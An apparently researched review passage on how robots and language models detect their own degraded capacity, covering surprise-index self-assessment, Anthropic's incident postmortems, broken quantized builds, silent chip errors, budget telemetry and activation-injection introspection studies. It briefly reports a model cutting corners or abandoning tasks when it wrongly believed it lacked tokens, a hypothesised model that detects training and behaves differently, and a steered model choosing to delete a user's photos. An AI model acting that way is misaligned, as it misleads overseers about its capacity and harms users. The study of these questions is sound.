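The measure of surprise is the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of everything less likely than what the robot observed:

SI(e) = Σ p(x), over all x with p(x) < p(e).

Suppose the world model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view: 20% for one, 50% for two, 25% for three, 4% for four and 1% for five. If the robot sees three, the less likely results are one, four and five, so the index is their total probability, 0.25. If it sees four, only five is less likely, so the index is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, seeing four craters triggers a new assessment, but seeing three doesn't. The robot computes an index for each quantity it monitors and uses the lowest. The test resembles the residual check in model-based fault detection, except that the threshold applies to a probability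 instead of a physical difference. Even if the model is perfect, four or five craters will appear 5% of the time, so some alarms will be false. These waste little more than computing time because the new forecast should match the old one.

Conlon and colleagues tested the ET-GOA algorithm on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three goals on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust zones made its movements erratic. It could detect craters and dust zones up to 10 squares away in every direction, and it monitored how many were in range. One version of the robot chose a goal at random, another chose the goal with the highest confidence at the start, and a third used ET-GOA to reassess and change goals on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with fixed obstacles and 100 in which the obstacles moved without warning at step 10.

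With fixed obstacles, both versions that assessed themselves made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved, ET-GOA beat both the random choice (p = 0.0001) and the single assessment at the start (p < 0.0001). A second experiment added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30, with 100 runs per condition. The robot's reported confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. In both experiments the surroundings changed but the robot was undamaged, so the results support using the algorithm after damage only by analogy.

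The follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), tested conditions closer to damage. The researchers had a simulated robot cross an area that halved its speed and disturbed its steering, roughly as a failing motor might. They then drove a real wheeled robot over sandbags. They ran 20 drives per condition and averaged the surprise index over each drive. Low values mean that the observations did not fit the predictions.

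| | Disturbance included in the world model | Same disturbance, missing from the model | Path blocked, obstacle missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Real robot | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The first two columns involve the same rough ground. The index therefore measures how wrong the model is, and a robot that moves badly in a way its model predicts will score well. Only the full assessment covers the task itself. It consists of 10 runs of a detailed simulator and took about 46 seconds, compared with an average of 0.003 seconds for a surprise check. Raising the threshold kept the robot's reported confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have given, but used more of the mission's time.

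The reported confidence weighs acceptable outcomes against unacceptable ones by how far each lies from the operator's limit, so it isn't a probability of success. If nine simulated runs finish one second inside a 60-second limit and the tenth finishes 100 seconds late, the late run outweighs the other nine even though the chance of success is 90%. This weighting may suit an operator who fears long delays, but it makes comparing the score with the share of tasks completed an unfair test of calibration.

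### Separate scores for separate causes

The confidence score is one part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a scheme that gives a robot five scores, each for a different part of its decision-making. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the scheme.

| Factor | Question it answers | What could lower it for a delivery robot |
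|---|---|---|
| User intent | Did the robot translate the instructions into the right task? | An ambiguous order |
| Model quality | Do its predictions match its observations? | A bent axle that the model leaves out |
| Solver quality | Is its planning program good enough for this task? | Too little computing time to compare routes |
| Expected outcome | Does the plan usually lead to an acceptable result? | An extra stop far from the goal |
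| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Averaging the factors into one score can hide what the operator should do. Suppose one robot scores 0.1 for model quality and 0.9 for expected outcome, while another scores 0.9 and 0.1. Both average 0.5, but the operator should inspect the first robot, because its optimistic forecast comes from a model that no longer fits it. The second robot needs an easier task, because its model is sound and predicts failure. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about athletes in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*. A capable athlete may be too far behind to win, and a poor one may misjudge the state of the game, so ability and expected result need separate scores.

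The solver quality score compares the results that the robot's planner achieves in simulation with those expected from a trusted planner, which may be too slow to run on the robot. It is impossible to run the trusted planner on every possible task in advance, so a second model is trained to predict its results on new tasks.

By 2022 the group could compute only solver quality and expected outcome, and they assumed the other factors were ideal. In particular, they computed expected outcome as if the world model were correct, but damage is likely to make it wrong. A damaged robot can therefore get a high outcome score because its model still describes an undamaged one. The surprise index has since provided a score for model quality, and a low value is a reason to distrust the outcome score.

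Estimates based on past experience lag behind damage. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a small humanoid robot stored success probabilities for its actions, such as 0.9 for "dance", so that it could answer questions about a task before, during and after it. The robot updates an action's probability after each attempt, and multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps only if it has no figure for the whole action. If a shoulder motor failed, the robot would presumably keep answering 0.9 until it had tried to dance again. A long record makes the lag worse. A robot that had succeeded 90 times in 100 and then failed 10 times in a row would still have a success rate of 82%.

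### What operators do with the reports

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether these reports help operators. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could steer the robot or let it drive itself, and could switch between the two or abort the mission at any time. They lost bonus points for failing or aborting, and a small amount for every manual move.

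The robot displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" on some tasks and nothing on others. For some participants the sentence was based on 100 simulations of the task, and for others it was random. Some participants also had a robot that drove well, while others had one that chose half its moves at random, and no participant knew which kind they had.

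Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report, an effect the paper describes as moderate (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also aborted more missions when the robot gave a report, so part of the improvement may come from people calling off missions that would have failed. The statistical test treated each task as independent, although every participant did several, so the result probably looks more certain than it is.

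Trust changed much less. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with informed reports, but neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. Israelsen and Ahmed describe an earlier study by Israelsen in which 255 people decided on 40 occasions whether to send out a delivery truck. Reports of solver quality, expected outcome or both strongly improved their scores, raised trust less and barely changed decision time.

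An operator should trust a damaged robot less, so higher trust isn't necessarily the right goal. In the 2022 experiment, participants steered more when the robot reported low confidence, but they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. People who can't tell an informed report from a random one are unlikely to discount the report of a robot whose self-model is out of date. The experiment may have included such a robot. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the informed reports always came from simulations of the good driver, even when the real robot made half its moves at random.

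### Damage that the model cannot express

All these methods detect a fault only if it causes a deviation that their model can represent. After the damage, Bongard and colleagues' program could change only the limb sizes in its candidate models, so it could represent a slipping foot or a faulty tilt sensor only as a wrong leg length. The robot in the 2024 study monitored only its position. If it had carried a gripper that failed, it would still have driven as predicted and triggered no new report.

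Even when a surprise triggers a new report, the report may still be wrong. Suppose a robot must cover 50 metres in 60 seconds and its world model assumes a speed of 1 metre per second. A failing motor halves the speed from the start, so the trip will take 100 seconds. After 10 seconds the robot has covered 5 metres instead of 10, and the test triggers a new report. If nothing changes the speed in the model, the new simulation predicts that the remaining 45 metres will take 45 seconds, which is within the 50 that are left. The simulation predicts failure only after 20 seconds, when the robot has lost the 10 seconds it had to spare. The robot detected the change early, but its estimate of what it could still do stayed wrong because its model still used the old speed.

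The successful reassessments in the 2024 study depended on the robot identifying the cause. A camera read a coded tag on the cardboard box in the robot's path, and the program added a box to the world model. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the real robot's position, so a fault in the robot's own sensors couldn't have corrupted that measurement. In 10 demonstration runs, the robot reported "very bad confidence" when the box blocked it and "very good confidence" after the supervisor steered it around the box. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the runs show that the system works but don't test how other operators would respond.

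Adding more checks helps only up to a point. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that a complex robot depends on so many assumptions that checking them all could take more computing than making the decisions, and that designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a surprising observation is also hard to interpret, because it may be a rare event that the model allows for or one that the model fails to explain.

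A robot can also ask for help when its situation is unfamiliar. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, tested this on camera images from a robot searching an office building for people. The program compares each scene with those it has stored, and if none is similar enough, it asks a person whether the robot is competent there. It learned that the robot could find people in corridors but not in lab rooms, where desks and chairs hid them. On a second pass, it didn't need to ask. But the program judges familiarity by the scene alone. If the robot's people-detection software failed, a corridor would still look familiar, and the robot would still report that it was competent there.

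## How language models lose capacity in service

A damaged robot can compare each movement with the one it predicted, but a language model in service usually has no similar check. Its only input is text, and many faults lie in software or chips that the text doesn't describe. The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has explained in detail two periods when its Claude models gave worse answers than they should have.

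### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The routing fault began on 5 August. Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a context window of a million tokens, a feature it was still preparing. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got far more bad answers than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

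A server's configuration isn't part of the conversation, so Sonnet 4 couldn't learn from the text that it was running on the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers, so it's unclear whether the fault left any trace in the model's activations.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that corrupted token probabilities on its TPU servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. This fault does produce evidence that the model can read, because every token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Both the model and the user could infer from a Thai word in an English sentence that something went wrong.

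The compiler fault affected the step that chooses the next token, in which the software narrows the choice to the most likely candidates and then draws one at random. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, because some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

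Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and "a" a probability of 0.03. If the software drops "Paris" and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the probability of "a" rises to 0.03/0.08, or about 0.38. This error occurs after the model's layers have run correctly, so the activations at that step would not reveal it. The model could detect the error only by reading the odd word once it was in the text.

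The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

### Why the benchmarks missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer with one wrong token in the middle may still score full marks.

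An average score hides a fault that affects few requests. If requests sent to the right servers succeed 70% of the time and misrouted requests succeed 50% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall rate only to 69.84%, a drop that only a very large test could detect. Misrouting 16% lowers it to 66.8%. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server cannot detect the routing fault, however many questions it contains. Anthropic has therefore said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

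The incident was a gray failure, since users noticed a problem that monitoring didn't detect. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. The complaints were still confusing, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

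Other serving software has similar faults. *Ekka* (2026), from the SyFI research group at the University of Washington, presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. In a silent error, the server keeps running but returns a well-formed wrong answer. The tool's first diagnosis was right for 80% of 17 real bugs, at about $30 a case. The tool also found four new bugs, which the developers confirmed.

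### Three changes to Claude Code

The problems in spring 2026 came from the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces six weeks of complaints to three changes, none of which affected the model's weights or the API developers use to send it requests directly.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected | What the model could read |
|---|---|---|---|
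| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Its past actions without most of the reasons for them |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The whole instruction |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The word "medium" in a model's prompt would not by itself show that the default had once been higher.

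The reasoning was deleted because of a bug in a change meant to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, and discards it after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after an hour would have to wait for the whole history to be processed again, so engineers tried to shorten it by deleting old reasoning once, at that point. The bug made the deletion repeat on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

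In principle, the model could have noticed that its history was full of edits with no reasons attached. But to interpret that gap, a model would have to know whether its earlier reasoning was supposed to be kept. Anthropic's documentation says the company removes earlier reasoning by default for Haiku 4.5 and older models, and keeps it for Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and for Sonnet 4.6 and its successors. The same gap is therefore normal for Haiku 4.5 but was a symptom of a fault in Opus 4.6.

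In the case of the length limits, the entire cause was an instruction the model could read in its prompt. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic had found no loss in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A model could have quoted the instruction exactly and still been unable to report its effect on performance, which Anthropic itself learned only by comparing results with and without the line.

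User complaints again drove the investigation. Neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and the deletion bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted to editing straight away. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in the audit, though the symptoms are consistent with it. A model working in a single session can't make a comparison like Laurenzo's because it doesn't have records from many sessions.

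Anthropic mentions no report by a model among the signals in either incident, so such reports played no known part in finding the six separate causes of degradation. An affected model could still have told a user that something was wrong, since nobody seems to have asked the models systematically.

Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the changes that had introduced the deletion bug, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out six days after Anthropic had fixed the bug. It was reviewing code, as a human could, rather than reporting on its own condition.

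### Compressed models that never worked

People who run a language model on their own computer usually download a version that someone else has compressed. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally, and tested all 305 eligible builds of models that can write code. Each build attempted 15 short programming tasks. Builds went on to a benchmark of 164 tasks if they solved two or fewer while less compressed builds of the same model did well. Seven of the 305 builds (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164 tasks, and six of those seven solved none. All seven were models with at most four billion weights, compressed to nominally 2 or 3 bits per weight.

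The compression method had ruined these models, and the files were not corrupted. Patodiya compressed the original weights again for five of the seven builds and got exactly the numbers in the library's files. The method skipped calibration on sample text, which GPTQ and AWQ include. With calibration, three of the four broken builds of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks, while the fourth stayed weak. A smaller model of the same family still worked after compression with the uncalibrated method, so an operator can't predict the damage from the method or the bit count and has to run a test.

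An earlier version of the study called the files defective because it compared them with calibrated builds from another distributor. Only a comparison with a build made by the same method could show whether the fault was in the files themselves or in the method.

The broken builds still produce text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. When Patodiya asked for a function that measures the length of a string, one build wrote unrelated words. Another wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no code to do it. Such a build has never worked, so it has no earlier conversation from before the damage to compare with its current output, and its prompt doesn't normally include the compression level.

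Patodiya also found two community files that failed because they lacked a chat template, the pattern that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The software fell back on a generic template, and the models solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks and often went on to invent further turns of conversation. With the correct template they solved 98 and 101. The weights were fine, and part of the cause was visible in the models' input, which had the unfamiliar format from the first token.

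Ollama was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026. The 15-task test takes about 30 seconds per build, and none of the 66 passing builds that Patodiya sampled proved non-functional. But the test covers only Python programming, so it would miss a build that had lost some other ability.

### Chips that compute wrongly without an error signal

Hardware can also degrade a model whose files and software are correct. Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) distinguishes it from errors that the hardware repairs and errors that the hardware detects but can't repair. Error-correcting codes protect a chip's memory by storing extra bits that reveal a change, but they don't check the chip's arithmetic.

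In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs with this defect from ByteDance's model-training clusters. Error counts, temperatures, clock speeds and status registers looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, because many errors appear only with particular operations and numbers. One GPU multiplied matrices wrongly only when the values fell within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Testing before deployment caught a quarter of the defects. Another 40% appeared only after about a year in use, so operators can't assume that a chip that passed its first tests is still sound.

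To find a defective GPU, the researchers run the same computation with the same data on a healthy one and check whether every bit of the output matches. Recording intermediate results in detail can hide the fault. It lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably by changing the timing. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, presents a system that looks for such errors while training continues.

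Both studies concern training, and there is less evidence about serving. Meta (2025) states that silent corruption can harm inference, the running of a finished model, as well as training. NVIDIA has called its effect on training and inference "poorly understood". Four of ByteDance's GPUs multiplied matrices wrongly, but their 16-bit circuits still worked, so much of the computation in a model served at 16 bits may be unaffected. Other defects first appeared in attention and normalisation, two steps that a model also performs when it answers a user.

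When such a chip makes an error, the wrong number enters the model's activations, and the model receives no message about it. Later steps may absorb the error or carry it through to the answer. Any trace would exist only for requests that used that chip.

### Supplying the model with telemetry

The telemetry that Anthropic documents for its models is mainly a count of tokens. A model can use this count to tell when it is running out of space, but not to detect a misrouted request, badly compressed weights or a faulty chip.

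Anthropic's documentation currently lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as receiving this count, but an earlier copy also listed Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Either the service changed or Anthropic corrected the page, so an operator should check whether the prompt contains the count before relying on a model's figure.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown that developers can request for most newer models. They set a total for one task, such as 100,000 tokens. If Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, the countdown falls to 95,000. If a tool then returns 2,800 tokens and Claude writes another 4,000, it falls to 88,200. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action. A separate limit cuts off any response that grows too long. Claude Code doesn't support these budgets.

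The countdown can be wrong if a developer's program replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic's server can then no longer count the tokens the deleted part used, so the program has to supply the remaining budget, and any mistake in that figure is passed to the model.

Giving a model an accurate count of its remaining tokens doesn't guarantee that it will use the count well. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Fortune (2025) reported that the model cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of space, even with plenty remaining. Cognition restored normal behaviour by enabling a million-token window while still limiting use to 200,000 tokens. Anthropic lists Sonnet 4.5 among the models that receive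 exact counts, so either it used them poorly or they didn't reach it in Devin.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five models forecast their own budget use. They recorded complete runs of a task, then replayed each run up to a given turn, told the same model how much budget it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In runs on real software bugs that eventually succeeded, the true figure fell within the range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. Every model guessed too low more often than too high on every kind of task. The correlation between task success and forecast quality was only about 0.35.

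The models were also slow to report that a run was failing. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

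Some of this forecasting needs no access to the model. In a simulated warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. Under that assumption, an agent that has spent $3,000 in 4 of 12 turns will need another $6,000. The models usually predicted storage space better than the formula did, but the formula was often about as good at predicting money.

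Other projects also show agents their remaining budget as they work. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) does this on the hypothesis that a model will adapt its strategy to the numbers without further training. *R^3-Bench* (2026) lets its tool-using agents see how much they have used and how much is left. It finds that models struggle to divide a shared budget among several problems. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) concludes that some current agents can't manage a token budget, but that most of the weakness it measured had other causes.

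Training helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for the remaining tokens still missed the true figure about half the time. When they tested models trained this way on a different task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

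## Whether a language model notices disturbed activations

When a faulty chip puts wrong numbers into a model's activations, the model could report the error only by detecting some internal trace of it. To test whether models can do this, researchers deliberately disturb a model's activations, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether it noticed anything.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, concept injection, adds a pattern that stands for a concept, such as bread, to the activations of a model whose text never mentions it. A typical version has six steps:

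1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer.
2. The experimenter does the same for many other words and subtracts their average from the bread activations. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that captures what is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials.
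4. While the model reads the next question, the experimenter multiplies the direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer.
5. The question is "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
6. A second language model grades the reply on whether it claims a detection and whether it names bread. Trials with no injection give the false-alarm rate.

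Suppose a layer had only three activations for each token, instead of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) for bread and (1, 3, 1) on average, the direction is the difference, (1, 2, 0). At a strength of 4, the experimenter adds four times the direction, (4, 8, 0).

Lindsey's best results, first published in October 2025, came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. At the layer and strength that worked best, these models detected and named the concept in about one in five trials, and they almost never claimed to detect a concept in control trials.

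Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3% and 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The detection rates leave out garbled replies, which strong injections often cause.

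The wording of the question also affects how well a model detects injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested seven prompts on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. The original prompt caused no false alarms, and neither did one stating that injections were rare. When the prompt didn't mention injection and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. An operator who doesn't know what has gone wrong would have to ask a similarly general question.

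The newest experiment, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), found almost no reports of the disturbance. Ferrara injected a direction for pain into three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights while they did a neutral task. In a new turn, each model chose one of five options to describe what had changed: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Ferrara then gave the same model the same transcript without any injection, to show how much it could infer from its own altered answer to the task.

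The two smaller models never named the pain in 35 of the 36 tested combinations of model version, wording and strength. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 from the transcript alone. The 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named it in 2,880 trials. Llama did slightly better at noticing that something had changed. In one combination at the highest strength, it signalled a change in 8 of 120 trials where it had not done so from the transcript alone.

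The injected state was strong enough to change what the models did. Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. A linear probe on the activations just before the report also distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The models' activations therefore contained clear information about the injected state, but the models failed to report it. Larger models might do better, since Ferrara's were all much smaller than the two that Lederman and Mahowald tested.

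### Dropout and noise at one sentence

Concept injection is a poor imitation of damage, because a broken chip wouldn't push activations towards a particular concept such as "bread". The push also makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply, so naming the concept correctly is weak evidence that the model noticed the disturbance. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided both problems by using disturbances that have no meaning. They took sentences of about 15 tokens from Wikipedia articles and disturbed the activations of one sentence with either dropout or Gaussian noise.

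Dropout sets each number to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected value the same. With p = 0.5, the numbers (2, 4, 6, 8) might become (4, 0, 12, 0). Gaussian noise changes each number by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The researchers disturbed the output of both parts in every layer. Dropout somewhat resembles dead components, and noise arithmetic errors, though neither copies a real fault.

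The researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights each. Each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, and the researchers took the most probable next token as the model's choice. They ran at least 1,000 trials per setting. The models wrote nothing before choosing, so they couldn't infer a disturbance from their own odd output.

In the easiest task, the models read two sentences and had to identify the one whose activations the experimenters had disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. Guessing would give 50%. Most models still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long, and the result also held when the prompt gave no advance warning of a disturbance.

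A model could succeed at this by choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The researchers therefore disturbed one of two sentences and asked about their content, for example which was about animals. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions right. All eight models answered more than 95% correctly until the disturbance became very strong. Most of them also gave the second sentence a higher probability when it was disturbed, so they weren't simply choosing the less probable sentence.

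These two tests set a range of disturbance strengths for each model. The range starts just below the weakest disturbance that affected the choice between sentences and ends at the strongest one at which the model still answered at least 95% of the content questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, it runs from a dropout rate of 0.18 to 0.54. A report within this range could serve as an early warning, because the model can still answer easy questions. Its performance on harder tasks may already have suffered.

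The next task was closer to a status report. The model saw one sentence and was asked, yes or no, whether the experimenters had applied a disturbance. On undisturbed sentences, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. For those models, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a strong disturbance by at least 5 for dropout and 7.6 for noise. If 5% of sentences were strongly disturbed, a "yes" would raise the probability of disturbance to at least 22% for dropout and 29% for noise.

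Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did worse than the other models. Olmo rarely answered "yes", even though it could pick which of two sentences was disturbed with more than 95% accuracy.

The disturbances didn't make the models say "yes" to everything. When the researchers asked questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model wrongly said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight stayed at or below 6.4%.

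Naming the disturbance was much harder. Most models scored above chance on average when they had to choose between "dropout" and "noise", but their accuracy often fell as the disturbance grew stronger, which suggests that they were not recognising it. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved with strength on both kinds. Even so, Qwen3-32B had a heavy preference for one answer:

| Qwen3-32B | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
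|---|---|---|
| Answers "dropout" after dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Answers "noise" after noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average of the two | 50.1% | 56.8% |

The model identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time with the labels "masking" and "jitter", which have roughly the same meanings but which it chose about equally often. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The two models' answers therefore seem to depend on what the words mean.

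Most of the other models could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt. Three passed 75% accuracy with up to nine pairs of examples, while Llama3.1-8B stayed at chance. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which again suggests that they already connected the right words with the disturbances.

Developers may not always want a model to notice a disturbance. Some use dropout during training and turn it off afterwards, so a model that recognises dropout could tell when it is being trained and behave differently. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test whether any model does this.

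### How a trace becomes an answer

Macar and colleagues traced the steps that determine whether Gemma-3-27B reports an injected concept. They used a separately trained approximation of parts of the model to find features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to particular kinds of input. In later layers, "gate" features push the answer towards "no" by default. In the layers just after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond more strongly as the disturbance grows and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the later layers.

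The default "no" comes from post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed a detection on about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. In Olmo, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues got a similar improvement by running DPO themselves, but not when they shuffled the preferences.

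Post-training also seems to hide real detections, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% of injections, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained list of numbers to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts the list was not trained on, without more false alarms. When the unmodified model reports no disturbance, its answer is therefore weak evidence that it has no trace of one.

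The experiments with dropout and noise fit this account. Before post-training, Olmo could locate a disturbed sentence almost perfectly, but it answered the yes-or-no question at chance. DPO then made it say "no" more often to questions with no clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads, but did not make it less sensitive to the disturbance. An operator might therefore learn more from such a model by asking which of two passages seems disturbed than by asking whether one is.

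*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines attention heads, the small units, dozens in each layer, that carry information from one token to another. It reaches a similar account without the separate approximation. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, accuracy at finding the right token was 54%, 44% and 66% for models with 4, 8 and 12 billion weights, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

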